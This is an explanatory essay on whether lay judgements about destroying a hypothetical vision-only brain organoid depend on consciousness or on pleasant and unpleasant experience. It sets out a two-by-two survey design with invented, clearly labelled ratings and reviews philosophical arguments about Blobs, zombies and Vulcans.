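# Consciousness or Valence: What Lay Judgements About Harming an Entity Depend On

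## The question and how an experiment can separate consciousness from valence

People tend to think it worse to harm a being that can feel pain than one that cannot. The reason might be that pain is unpleasant, or that a being in pain is having an experience and people give weight to experience of any kind. Sawai, Hayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping the Ethical Issues of Brain Organoid Research and Application*, mention a case that separates these two reasons. Brain organoids are small pieces of human neural tissue that scientists grow from stem cells, and we can imagine one with a well-developed visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, but no pain system. Suppose it is conscious and sees something, perhaps only brightness when a lamp goes on, but never suffers or enjoys anything.

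Sawai and colleagues compare two moral views on whether destroying the organoid matters for its own sake. According to the first, only experiences that are good or bad for the subject have moral value, so the seeing organoid has no claim on anyone. According to the second, any conscious experience has moral value, so the organoid has a claim merely because it sees. Philosophers disagree about which view is right. Researchers have run a small number of experiments to find out which view fits lay people's judgements, and the imagined organoid is a convenient test case.

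### What brain organoids are

Stem cells are immature cells that can develop into specialised types. Researchers can take them from embryos or make them by reprogramming an adult's skin cells. Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026) describes how researchers get the cells to form a small sphere, set it in a sticky supporting substance and let it grow, either unguided or with a mix of molecules that steers it towards one region of the brain. After about a month the result is a brain organoid, a tuft roughly a millimetre wide. Its neurons organise themselves and fire electrical signals, but it is not a small brain. It typically has tens of millions of neurons, against 86 billion in an adult human, according to Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022)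 also point out in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* that no sensory input sets off an organoid's electrical activity, and that the activity produces no behaviour.

Two organoid experiments are partial exceptions. One group grew organoids in which light-sensitive cells connected directly to cerebral neurons, and the tissue responded to light. Sawai and colleagues deny that this amounts to vision, because the organoid lacked the route the signal takes in a body, from the light-sensitive cells along the optic nerve to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and then to the visual cortex. A Stanford laboratory has also joined four organoids into a model of the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain. The bioethicist Alta Charo explains in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) that this network lacks the circuitry to feel pain.

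Most scientists think no existing organoid is conscious. Weiler (2026) reports in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* that the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni shares this view, although she can conceive of conscious organoids in the future and has proposed, with Stanislas Dehaene, a way to test for them. Wood and colleagues think confident dismissals are premature because so little is known about what consciousness requires. The answer also depends heavily on which theory of consciousness one starts from. Niikawa and colleagues note that integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system integrates information, would allow for consciousness even in present organoids, while the enactive theory, which requires a body that interacts with its surroundings, rules it out for any organoid in a dish.

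An experiment on lay judgements doesn't need an answer, because the researcher stipulates what the imagined organoid feels. Organoids also suit such an experiment better than animals do. People told about a mouse that sees will also imagine it feeling hunger and fear, because they know what mice are like. They have no such knowledge of organoids, so it is easier, though not certain, that they will imagine only the experience described. The vision-only case may also have practical interest. The legal analysis *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* suggests that if organoids ever become conscious, they will have experiences that are neither positive nor negative before they feel pain and pleasure.

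### Consciousness, valence and moral status

*Consciousness and Morality* (Shepherd and Levy, 2020) distinguishes four uses of the word "consciousness". Creature consciousness is being awake, as opposed to asleep or knocked out. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, planning and the control of action. Self-consciousness is the capacity to think of oneself as oneself. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience of any kind. A being has it if there is something it is like to be that being. The vision-only organoid has phenomenal consciousness, but its description doesn't imply that it has self-consciousness or can reason or plan. From here on, "consciousness" by itself means phenomenal consciousness.

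Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience. Pain has negative valence and joy has positive valence. An experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, as a faint awareness of grey light might be, is valence-free. Affective consciousness is experience that has valence. Many writers use "sentience" for the capacity to feel pain and pleasure. Many also treat sentience as the same thing as consciousness, but Sawai and colleagues observe that this may be wrong, since some conscious experiences may have no valence. Someone who treats the two as the same cannot describe the seeing organoid as conscious but not sentient.

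An entity has moral status if it matters to some degree, for its own sake, in moral decisions. Smashing a violin may wrong its owner, but nobody owes anything to the violin. Shepherd and Levy hold that if an entity has moral status, there is at least some reason not to harm it, kill it or frustrate its interests. Other considerations can outweigh that reason, so a person may grant an organoid some moral status and still approve of destroying it for medical research.

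### Why pain alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose a survey finds people less willing to destroy an organoid that feels pain than one that feels nothing. The first organoid differs from the second both in being conscious and in having an unpleasant experience. People who care only about unpleasantness will object more to destroying the organoid in pain, but so will people who care about any experience at all. Even a very large survey could not tell these two groups apart using only this comparison. A test also needs a being that is conscious without feeling anything good or bad, which the vision-only case is meant to supply.

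Even a perfect survey would show only what people's judgements about moral status respond to, which is a matter of psychology. What actually gives a being moral status is an ethical question, and the answer could be different. People might respond to mere consciousness although only valence confers moral status, or they might ignore something that does confer it. Shepherd and Levy discuss a medical case from 2006, in which researchers asked a patient in a vegetative state, who gave no outward sign of awareness, to imagine playing tennis. Her brain scans looked like those of healthy people following the same instruction. Very many people took such evidence of consciousness to mean that these patients have a higher moral status than anyone had thought. Shepherd and Levy treat that reaction as a fact about people's intuitions and ask separately whether the intuition is justified. The reaction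 also doesn't show which part of consciousness people had in mind, because a conscious patient may be able to suffer as well as see and think.

Asking people directly has a similar problem. Sawai, Koike and Kataoka (2026), in *Japanese attitudes toward human brain organoid research*, asked 326 Japanese adults which capacities would concern them in future organoids. Pain concerned 78% of them, sensory experiences such as seeing and hearing 68%, and pleasure 62%. The question about the senses did not say that the organoid would feel no pain, and a respondent who pictured an organoid that could see may well have pictured one that could also suffer. The 68% figure is therefore weak evidence that experience without valence matters to people. Respondents could also be concerned about where the technology is heading without thinking that the organoid itself matters.

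### The two-by-two design

A better method is to vary pain and vision separately. Researchers did this in an earlier survey of 357 English speakers, and Sawai, Koike and Kataoka note that participants' judgements shifted with both. The researcher writes four descriptions of a future organoid, in which it has no sensations, feels only brightness in light, feels only pain when someone stimulates it, or feels both. The researcher then randomly assigns each participant one description. Everyone rates the same statement, for example that it is morally permissible to destroy such an organoid, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). This rating is a permissibility judgement, and a lower number means a stronger objection. Because the groups are random, a difference between their averages that is too large to be luck must come from the descriptions.

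Different accounts of what people care about predict different average ratings. The ratings below and the sizes of the drops are invented, so only the pattern across each row matters.

| What counts for people | Neither | Vision only | Pain only | Both | Main effect of pain | Main effect of vision | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only valence | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the bare presence of consciousness | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
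| Each kind of experience, with its own weight | 5 | 4.7 | 4 | 3.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Bare consciousness a little, pain more | 5 | 4.7 | 4 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

If only valence counts, adding sight does not change the rating. If only the presence of consciousness counts, the first experience of any kind lowers the rating by a full point and a second lowers it no further, because the organoid was already conscious. If each kind of experience has its own weight, the reductions add up, so sight (0.3) and pain (1) together lower the rating by 1.3. In the last row, consciousness itself lowers the rating by 0.3 and the unpleasantness of pain lowers it by a further 0.7. Both reductions already apply to an organoid in pain, so adding sight leaves the rating at 4.

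A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes. In the third row, the two groups without vision average 4.5 (from 5 and 4) and the two groups with vision average 4.2 (from 4.7 and 3.7), so the main effect of vision is a drop of 0.3. Only the first row has no main effect of vision, so if vision makes a real difference, people are responding to something besides the pain in the description.

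A main effect can mislead on its own, though, because it averages over cases that may differ greatly. In the second row, vision has a main effect of 0.5, which is the average of a one-point drop for organoids without pain and no drop for organoids with pain. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. The last column measures it as the drop due to vision without pain minus the drop due to vision with pain.

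In a real experiment, people who read the same description give different ratings. The usual method for such data, analysis of variance, compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one so large, by convention less than one time in twenty. Significance is a poor measure of a difference's size, so researchers often report partial eta squared. This is the variation due to a factor as a share of that variation plus the error variation, which is the variation that the factors leave unexplained.

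If each group in the third row has 100 people and the standard deviation within groups is 1.5 points, the average ratings for the two vision conditions, with 200 people each, are 0.15 below and 0.15 above the overall average. Squaring 0.15 and adding up over all 400 people gives 9. The corresponding sum for pain is 400 times 0.5 squared, or 100, and the error variation is about 891. Partial eta squared is therefore 9/(9 + 891) = 0.01 for vision and 100/(100 + 891), or about 0.10, for pain. The effect of pain is a little over three times that of vision in rating points but ten times as large in partial eta squared, because that measure uses squared differences. The tenfold ratio therefore doesn't mean that people care ten times as much about pain.

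### When people suspect hidden pain

The last row of the table has a rival explanation. Suppose people care only about valence, and being certain that the organoid feels pain lowers their rating of destroying it by one point. Participants read that the organoid sees but feels no pain, yet on average they still think there is a 30% chance that it does. This lowers the vision-only rating by 0.3 points, from 5 to 4.7. The other two ratings stay at 4 because those descriptions already include pain. The averages are then 5, 4.7, 4 and 4, exactly as they would be if people cared a little about bare consciousness and more about pain. No analysis of those four averages can show which explanation is true, however many people took part.

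The suspicion is plausible. Charo expects the mere existence of the pain-pathway model to create a public perception problem about suffering, even though the model cannot feel anything.

The pattern in the third row would be harder to explain this way, because there sight lowers the rating even when the organoid is certainly in pain. People would have to suspect some further unpleasantness, such as distress at a glaring light or a worse pain than the description mentions. So it matters whether a study finds an interaction, but a small one is easy to miss. In the last row the interaction is twice the main effect of vision, 0.3 against 0.15, but with groups of equal size its margin of error is also twice as wide, so a study is equally likely to detect either. With 100 people in each group and the scatter assumed above, it would usually detect neither. A significant effect of vision without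 a significant interaction is therefore only mild evidence that sight and pain have separate weights. To get further, a researcher has to ask participants what they thought the organoid felt.

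## The view that only pleasant or unpleasant experience counts

Someone can accept that the seeing organoid is conscious and still deny that it has moral status, on the grounds that nothing can go well or badly for it. It sees brightness when the lamp is on and stops seeing it when the lamp goes off, but on this view it is no better or worse off either way.

### Interests and the capacity to suffer

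Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, traces this view back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1789 made "Can they suffer?" the test of whether a being counts. Peter Singer gave a reason for it in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he called the capacity for suffering and enjoyment "a prerequisite for having interests at all". On this argument, treating a being as having moral status means taking its interests into account, and a being that can neither suffer nor enjoy things has no interests to take into account.

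In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies defends a version of this view that he calls affective sentientism, which holds that a being has moral status only if it is capable of affective consciousness. The capacity is enough, so people in dreamless sleep keep their moral status, as do people whose depression has dulled their feelings. Affective consciousness also covers more than bodily sensation, which Smithies illustrates with a borrowed case of an injured motorcyclist whose anaesthetic has removed all sensation but who feels pleased to have survived. Anyone imagining the vision-only case therefore has to remove more than pain, because an organoid that liked the light or found it tedious would have affective consciousness.

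In *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, Lavazza (2020) holds that living beings can have moral status because they have "subjective interests", meaning interests in having or not having particular experiences and in not being harmed. His examples for organoids are pain and suffering, which researchers might cause by inducing a disease in the tissue. Although organoids have no body and brain tissue has no pain sensors, amputees can feel pain in a missing limb, so an isolated brain might also feel something like pain.

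Lavazza fits this view only partly, however. His definition doesn't mention valence, and he also suggests that an organoid's human origin could give it moral status. To conclude that the seeing organoid has no subjective interests, we also have to assume that a being has no interest in an experience it neither likes nor dislikes. Most of the philosophical argument is about this assumption.

### A creature that sees only brightness

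Lee (2018), in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, asks whether consciousness has intrinsic value, meaning that it is good for its own sake, as pleasure seems to be and money does not. According to the Positive View, every experience has some intrinsic value just because it is conscious, though the badness of a particular experience can outweigh that value. Thomas Nagel held a strong form of this view. He thought that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". According to the Neutral View, which Lee favours, consciousness is neither good nor bad in itself, and pleasure is good and pain bad because of how they feel. Lee leaves room for features other than valence to make an experience good or bad. From here on, the Neutral View includes the claim that only valence does so, because that version gives no weight to mere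 sight.

Lee first rejects one argument for the Positive View because it shows only that some experiences are valuable. The argument is that consciousness is intrinsically valuable, since without it nobody could enjoy a meal or love anyone, and few people would accept great wealth if it meant never experiencing anything again. But if a property had intrinsic value whenever some instances of it did, existence would have it too, because some things exist in a state of pleasure. By the same reasoning, consciousness would also be intrinsically bad, because some experiences are agony. Lee imagines a philosopher in Hell, where every life is unending pain, fear and despair. This philosopher makes the same mistake by generalising from bad experiences to the conclusion that consciousness is bad in itself.

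We therefore need an experience with nothing good or bad about it. Lee asks us to compare two worlds that contain one creature each. In the first, the creature's only experience is of slight brightness, and it has no valence. In the second, the creature is always in dreamless sleep. The worlds are otherwise as similar as possible, and the question is whether the first is better.

Before answering, people need to distinguish preferring the first world from judging it better. Many would prefer a world full of light to a completely dark one, but few would claim that light is good for its own sake. People may also be responding to brightness in particular, so Lee suggests replacing it with a low rumble, a salty taste or a bare sensation of touch, and checking whether the judgement stays the same. This check isn't possible in a survey with questions only about brightness.

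With both precautions in place, Lee finds the world with the conscious creature no better. He also doubts that we could justify creating such experiences if we could make existing ones more pleasant instead.

A supporter of the Positive View can disagree, but must then say how much value consciousness has. Lee tests this by replacing the brightness with pain and asking how severe the pain must be before the world with the conscious creature is no better than the other. If consciousness has substantial value, a world whose sole inhabitant only ever feels mild pain could be better than one whose inhabitant feels nothing. Lee finds this hard to believe for any degree of pain. He points out that few people would think it better for a dental patient to be conscious during a root canal.

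The supporter can weaken the claim and say that consciousness has so little value that even the faintest pain outweighs it. Lee finds this more plausible but thinks it makes the dispute less important. He also warns that weak intuitions are especially easy to confuse with preferences. In the version of the Positive View he likes best, value grows with the amount of consciousness, although there is no agreed way to measure that amount. On that version, a creature that sees only slight brightness would presumably have very little value.

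All of this depends on Lee's own reaction to the two worlds, which he doesn't claim everyone shares. He has met people who think the Neutral View is obviously correct, people who find the Positive View more intuitive, and people who can't decide. He also makes no claim about which acts are morally permissible. Drawing a conclusion about moral status from the Neutral View requires the assumption that a being has moral status only if it has some property that is good or bad in itself, and Lee draws that conclusion only conditionally.

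### The Blob and the resonance constraint

Smithies argues directly about moral status, and his argument doesn't require the Neutral View. He is willing to grant that consciousness has some kind of intrinsic value, as a beautiful landscape might even if nobody could ever see it, but he denies that consciousness is always good for the being that has it. He assumes that all and only welfare subjects, beings for which things can be good or bad, have moral status. He thinks it is awesome that consciousness arose in the world whose single creature feels only pain, but unfortunate for the creature. He sees no conflict between these reactions, because only the second is about the creature's welfare.

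Smithies's test case is the Blob, an alien that looks like a blobfish and drifts on the ocean floor, unable to move itself. It has sensations, perceptions and simple thoughts, such as that something is red, but no affective consciousness. It does not care whether red things are present or whether it continues to exist. Chalmers discusses a simpler blob that only has occasional experiences of brightness, much like the vision-only organoid. Smithies argues that we cannot benefit a Blob by moving red things towards it or harm it by taking them away. We can destroy it, as we can destroy a plant or a machine, but in his view we do not wrong it by doing so.

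Smithies uses a human case to respond to the claim that destroying the Blob harms it by depriving it of consciousness. If an accident were about to leave him permanently comatose, he would not prefer a future in which he experienced a single unchanging tone to one in which he experienced nothing. The tone might be better for people who did prefer it, because it would satisfy their desire, but the Blob has no desires to satisfy.

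The general principle behind this is the resonance constraint, which Peter Railton proposed in 1986. It holds that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must have some connection with what that person would find compelling or attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. Railton thought that a conception of someone's good that might not engage them at all would be "intolerably alienated". Smithies infers from the constraint that a being is a welfare subject only if it has intrinsic desires, meaning that it wants something for its own sake. Since the Blob wants nothing, it is not a welfare subject and so has no moral status.

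The seeing organoid fails the same condition. But Smithies also wants to exclude beings that pursue goals without feeling anything about them, such as the philosophical Vulcan, an imagined being that consciously perceives, thinks and acts but has no affective consciousness. Because such beings might seem to have desires, he uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on any radio he sees switched off. The man is disposed to turn radios on, but he has no wish to hear anything and takes no pleasure in doing it.

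Smithies thinks this disposition gives the man no reason to turn on a radio, whereas a genuine desire would. If you want gin, you have some reason to order it, even if you also have reasons not to. The man feels no attraction that would make turning on radios seem worth doing. On this account, intrinsic desires give reasons for action only because they dispose us to have such feelings. It follows that a being without affective consciousness has no intrinsic desires, even if it pursues goals, and so, by the resonance constraint, it has no welfare or moral status.

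### Doubts about the argument

Chalmers rejects affective sentientism, but he is unsure about the blob. He is somewhat inclined to think that a simple capacity to experience light gives a being at least some moral status. One possible reason is that any experience acquaints a being with something and so allows it some meaningful engagement with the world. His intuition about the blob is much weaker than his intuitions about beings that consciously feel, think or act, and he accepts that it may be wrong. Even if it is, he would give moral status to beings with conscious thought or agency, whether or not they have feelings. So he and Smithies are much closer on the vision-only case than on Vulcans.

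Chalmers is inclined to reject Railton's resonance constraint, because he thinks consciousness could be valuable for a being that has no attitude towards it. He also suspects that a blob would find its experience attractive if it were sufficiently rational, which would satisfy the constraint. This second reply seems weaker. Railton's wording allows us to ask what a being would want if it were rational, but Smithies requires welfare subjects to actually have desires. It is also unclear why the preferences of an imaginary rational blob should determine what is good for the real one, which cannot find anything attractive.

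The first reply is harder to dismiss. Railton illustrates his idea with a universe of only stones, where nothing is good or bad because nothing matters to stones. But stones lack both consciousness and desires, so the example cannot show which of the two makes the difference. A survey that compares an organoid in pain with one that feels nothing has the same flaw. To separate the explanations, we need a being that is conscious but wants nothing, like the Blob. People who disagree about the Blob will probably disagree about the constraint too.

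Smithies has an argument that doesn't rely on intuitions about the Blob. He and Chalmers both think that a being without consciousness has no welfare, though Chalmers is less certain, and this needs explaining. Smithies's explanation is that welfare requires desires, and desires require a capacity for feeling. Chalmers suggests instead that things can be meaningful, and therefore valuable, only to a conscious being. He calls this explanation speculative, but it avoids the disputed premise that feelings are what make desires into reasons. Chalmers thinks that the man with the radios does have some reason to turn them on, and that a judgement that science is important can justify working on it without any accompanying feeling. Smithies objects that a belief about value can only pass on the support of the reasons behind it. Chalmers replies that a similar objection would apply to mathematical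 beliefs, and that philosophers have familiar ways of answering it, such as accepting that some beliefs are justified without further support.

One can also doubt that consciousness is good in itself and still count the light-only creature as a welfare subject, as Lee (2025) does in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*. He imagines a being called Zero that can only ever experience grey, which it finds neither pleasant nor unpleasant. He argues that Zero has a welfare level of zero, which is different from having no welfare level. Similarly, a photon has zero electric charge, whereas the number three has no charge value at all. Since a being that could feel only pleasure would be a welfare subject, as would one that could feel only pain, he sees no good reason to exclude Zero, which falls halfway between them.

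Lee assumes that welfare subjects have moral status, so on his view Zero has it too. He admits it is not obvious that Zero is a welfare subject, and he quotes Kahane and Savulescu, who doubt that a stream of random, hedonically neutral sensations could involve "interests of any kind". Even if he is right, it is hard to see what Zero would lose by being destroyed, because its welfare would have stayed at zero however long it lived.

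### What the view predicts about lay judgements

If lay people believe that only valence counts, learning that an organoid sees brightness should not change how permissible they think destroying it is, whether or not it also feels pain. People who think of the organoid as Lee thinks of Zero should give the same ratings if they judge the act by how much welfare the organoid loses.

A lower rating for the seeing organoid would be evidence against this account of what people care about, but it could have other explanations. People who care only about valence might suspect hidden pain, or imagine that the organoid enjoys the light, so that destroying it takes away a pleasure. They might also object for reasons unrelated to its moral status. Smithies notes that neither a rainforest nor a valuable artwork has moral status, but that it would be monstrous to destroy either for one's own convenience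 because beings with moral status value them. Some participants might feel the same way about a piece of tissue that can see. Finding no difference in ratings would not settle the matter either, because people might give consciousness a value too small for the study to detect.

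## The view that any conscious experience counts

### Refusing to become a zombie

The philosopher Charles Siewert argues for the value of consciousness by asking whether we would be willing to lose it. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) retells the choice as an offer of tasty food that would remove your consciousness and change nothing else. You would keep your memories, you could still tell your life story, and nobody who met you would notice a difference. You would be a philosophical zombie, an imagined being that is like a human in body or behaviour but has no consciousness. The blog's author expects most people to refuse the food, and Siewert thinks a life without consciousness would be little better than death.

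If you refuse to become a zombie that keeps your behaviour and memories, you may be refusing because you would lose every pleasure, rather than because you value consciousness itself. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, a later version of his paper, says that becoming a zombie would deprive him of experiences he values for their own sake, such as enjoying wine or thinking about philosophy. He could refuse for that reason and still see no value in perception or thought as such. As in a survey that compares only an organoid in pain with one that feels nothing, consciousness and valence change together, so the refusal doesn't show which one matters.

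We could improve the thought experiment by supposing that you will lose all your feelings anyway and can decide only whether to go on consciously seeing and thinking. Anyone who would give something up to go on doing so values something besides valence. But they might refuse to trade a rich mental life for a coma and still care as little as Smithies does about hearing a single unchanging tone.

Our preferences about our own lives are also a poor guide to which beings have moral status. Chalmers would not choose to become a Vulcan, because a Vulcan's experience is so much poorer than a human's, but he thinks killing one is about as bad as killing a human. A question closer to moral status is whether a zombie's life can be good or bad for the zombie. Kriegel (2022), in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, reports a strong intuition that it never is. He considers five explanations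 of this intuition, and the option of rejecting it, and finds considerable problems with all of them. So people who share the intuition may still disagree about what zombies lack.

### One human or five Vulcans

Chalmers asks you to choose whether a runaway trolley kills one conscious human or five zombies. He would save the human, and he is more confident of this when there is only one zombie. The one-zombie case tests whether consciousness counts at all, and the five-zombie case tests whether it counts for a great deal.

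To find out whether zombies have any moral status, he puts a single conscious chicken on one track and a planet of zombies on the other. His intuitions are unclear, but in practice he would kill the chicken, partly out of caution. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens, he thinks it reasonable to save a thousand zombies rather than one chicken. Survey participants might likewise object to destroying an organoid because they are unsure whether it matters.

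Chalmers then replaces the zombies with Vulcans, which are conscious but have no feelings, unlike the *Star Trek* characters, who have emotions and control them. A philosophical Vulcan would never eat good food for enjoyment, but it might want to advance science or help the people around it because it judges these goals important. Chalmers thinks we should not kill five Vulcans to save one human. He also thinks it would be monstrous to kill one Vulcan to save yourself an hour's drive.

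These two cases support claims of different strength. A being needs only a little moral status for its life to outweigh an hour's drive. If lives simply add up, someone who refuses to sacrifice five Vulcans for a human must think that each Vulcan matters at least a fifth as much as the human. Chalmers goes further and gives Vulcans full moral status, meaning they matter as much as ordinary humans and in the same way. He allows that feelings might decide a choice between one human and one Vulcan, for example if the human's future would be joyful.

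Chalmers admits that his first judgement about Vulcans is something of a brute intuition, so he adds an argument about people with a very narrow range of feeling, whose best moments are barely pleasant and whose worst are barely unpleasant. If these people matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see how the tiny difference between them and Vulcans could separate full moral status from none. If they matter only a fraction as much, that suggests that real people with muted emotions matter much less than people who feel things intensely, which Chalmers finds obviously false and monstrous.

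A defender of affective sentientism will probably say that people with faint feelings matter fully, because they have the capacity for feeling, and that Vulcans don't matter at all. A very small difference would then decide whether a being matters fully or not at all, but Chalmers may have to accept the same kind of result. We can imagine a series of beings whose conscious thought becomes simpler and fainter until the last has none. If conscious thought gives full moral status, moral status will drop sharply somewhere near the end of this series, unless it fades along with the thought.

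### Could there be Vulcans, and would they want anything?

Someone might object that Vulcans are impossible because every conscious state is at least slightly pleasant or unpleasant. Chalmers replies that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem to have no valence, and that standard scientific models of feeling include neutral states. He also finds it hard to deny that there is a neutral point between positive and negative states. These are good reasons to believe that neutral experiences exist, but weaker reasons to believe that a creature could have only neutral experiences. Real cases only partly resemble Vulcans. Chalmers mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but who has plenty of positive experiences.

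Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, thinks that valence is present throughout human thinking, in feelings of effort, curiosity or ease, but doubts that anyone can show that thinking must involve such feelings. The vision-only case similarly depends on the assumption that experience can occur without valence. If all experience had valence, an organoid could not see brightness without liking or disliking it a little, so a researcher could not correctly describe it as seeing without feeling.

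Smithies also objects that Vulcans have no desires, and so no interests to harm. Chalmers answers that Vulcans have goals, believe these goals are worth pursuing and act accordingly, as we ordinarily expect of someone with desires. He also cites neuroscientists who argue that different brain systems produce "wanting" and "liking", so that each can occur without the other. This distinction shows at most that a creature can be motivated without pleasure on a given occasion. Chalmers goes further in concluding that a creature with no capacity for feeling could also be motivated, though he sees no reason in principle why it couldn't be.

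Smithies objects to this answer because, if motivation is all that desire requires, zombies have desires too, and we can no longer explain why Vulcans would have moral status and zombies would not. Chalmers is willing to grant zombies desires of this kind. He has the intuition that such desires are enough for moral status in a conscious creature. He doesn't have the same intuition about zombies, though his views on them remain unsettled. This distinguishes the two cases but doesn't explain what consciousness adds to a desire.

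Jonathan Birch proposes, in an answer Shepherd quotes, that a rational being that endorses its own goals has morally significant interests whether or not it has feelings about them. Consciousness raises its moral status, he says, because the being then experiences the events that promote or frustrate those interests. David DeGrazia doubts that a being has anything at stake if it doesn't care emotionally about its aims. His example is angels who do what is right simply because it is right and feel nothing when they succeed or fail.

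Shepherd is drawn to both judgements. He sometimes sees the angels as like a supercomputer that solves moral problems, which nobody need worry about turning off. Yet the longer he thinks about Vulcans, the less sure he becomes that only valence counts, and he later uses them to argue against the view that consciousness is required at all. If a philosopher who works on these cases wavers, a single survey answer about a Vulcan may not reveal a settled opinion.

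### Vulcans as valuable things

Smithies finds it intuitive that we should not kill a Vulcan for convenience, but he thinks this intuition is unreliable evidence of moral status. He thinks a Vulcan's life could matter only in the way a rainforest does, because other beings value it. He explains Chalmers's hesitation over the planet of zombies in the same way, suggesting that conscious beings might value the zombies enough to justify sacrificing a chicken for them.

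Chalmers replies that killing the Vulcan would be just about as bad even if we stipulate that its death affects no other being with moral status. He adds that his intuition concerns how much Vulcans matter, and in what way, as well as whether we may kill them.

The five-to-one case supports him. Most people would let a valuable painting burn to save a stranger, so someone who would let the human die to save five Vulcans is probably not treating them like paintings. The stipulation is less useful in practice, because people may not reason as if it were true. Someone who imagines a Vulcan scientist can easily imagine colleagues who miss it and discoveries that nobody will now make.

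### Conscious motivation

Luke Roelofs suggests a compromise that gives moral status to Vulcans but not to zombies. As Shepherd quotes the argument, an entity has moral status if and only if it has morally significant interests. An entity's interests must be able to motivate it, and the relevant sort of motivation requires consciousness. Roelofs concludes that an entity has moral status if and only if it is capable of conscious states that motivate it. These states include feelings and may also include a conscious judgement that something is worth doing. An organoid that sees brightness but has no inclination to act on it has no such states.

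The argument gives a better reason for excluding the organoid than for including Vulcans. If its premises are true, a being without conscious motivation has no moral status. To show that every being with conscious motivation has moral status, we also need to assume that such motivation is enough to give a being interests. Smithies would reject this assumption for Vulcans, because he thinks only feelings can motivate action in the right way. Shepherd questions a different step, asking why motivation without feeling must be conscious to count.

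Chalmers prefers this view to affective sentientism but worries that it still excludes too much. He imagines a pure thinker, which has rich conscious thoughts about mathematics or philosophy but no senses, feelings or motivation to act. He thinks killing it would be a very serious wrong, comparable to killing an ordinary human. One could respond that a pure thinker wants to think and so has some conscious motivation. Chalmers can imagine removing that motivation too, leaving only a brute disposition to think, but he is less sure that such a being is possible.

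### What Vulcans leave untested

The pure thinker has thoughts and Vulcans have both thoughts and goals, but the seeing organoid has neither. Chalmers says that Vulcans' moral status probably comes from their cognitive and agentive consciousness, the experience of thinking and of acting. Someone could therefore agree with him about every Vulcan case and still give no moral weight to an experience of brightness.

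People might also refuse to kill a Vulcan out of respect for its autonomy, which has little to do with its experience. Mogensen argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it. On that view, a Vulcan scientist could have a claim to be left alone because it runs its own life.

Comparing a Vulcan with a zombie that has identical goals would partly solve this problem. Both would plan and act, and neither would feel anything pleasant or unpleasant, so if people thought it worse to kill the Vulcan, they would be valuing something about consciousness besides its valence. But they might care only about conscious thought. Smithies points out that his Blob counts as a Vulcan under Chalmers's definition, since it is conscious and has no feelings. He suspects that the view seems plausible mainly because we picture Vulcans who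 live much as we do.

The vision-only case is a more exact test because it removes thoughts and goals as well. It is also harder for anyone who thinks all experience counts, because they have so little left to appeal to. Chalmers is at least somewhat attracted to the view that consciousness of any kind gives a being partial moral status and conscious thought gives it full moral status, though he finds neither claim obvious. His tentative support for the seeing organoid is therefore support only for partial status, which can be very slight.

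### How much should a glimmer of light count?

People who think that any experience counts can still disagree about how much each experience counts. They might give every conscious being the same moral status, so that the organoid would matter as much if it saw a faint glow as if it saw a whole landscape. In *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, Van der Deijl-Kloeg (2025) argues that sentient beings have moral status because they have a level of welfare, not because consciousness is valuable to them. This could perhaps support giving them all equal status. If a being that sees only grey has a welfare level of zero, as Lee argues, it could have moral status without gaining anything from its experience.

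Others might think that a being matters more the more it experiences. Smithies, describing the view that all conscious beings have moral status, allows that the degree may depend on how complex their minds are. A stricter variant gives no moral status to a being whose experience falls below some threshold of complexity. Shepherd objects that if seeing brightness, hearing a sound and feeling a touch each have no value, it is unclear why a large enough collection of such experiences should have any. He imagines an organoid with vivid and varied visual experiences and still finds that it has no more interests than a plant. His objection about combining experiences is a problem for the threshold view, but not for someone who gives even the simplest experience a little value.

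A third group might give a little weight to consciousness itself and more to its being pleasant or unpleasant.

The table shows what these opinions predict, again using invented permissibility ratings. It also includes an organoid that sees detailed scenes, a case that is not in the two-by-two design.

| What counts for people | No experience | Brightness only | Detailed scenes only | Pain only | Brightness and pain |
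|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any consciousness, equally | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Richer consciousness more, whatever its valence | 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Consciousness a little, with valence adding to it | 5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4 | 4 |
| Both richness and valence | 5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4 | 3.7 |

If richness matters, seeing detailed scenes should lower the rating more than seeing brightness does, and brightness should lower it further even when the organoid is already in pain. If valence matters, pain should lower the rating more than brightness does. If richness matters only above a threshold, brightness alone would leave the rating at 5, and only detailed scenes would lower it. A study that tested no visual experience richer than brightness could therefore find no effect of vision even among people who care about rich experience without valence.

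The second row relies on the assumption that people regard a simple pain as no richer than a simple glow, but they may think of pain as more intense or complex. If so, pain will lower the rating more than brightness does, even if its unpleasantness makes no difference to them. A researcher could check this by replacing the pain with an equally strong but neutral sensation, such as pressure.

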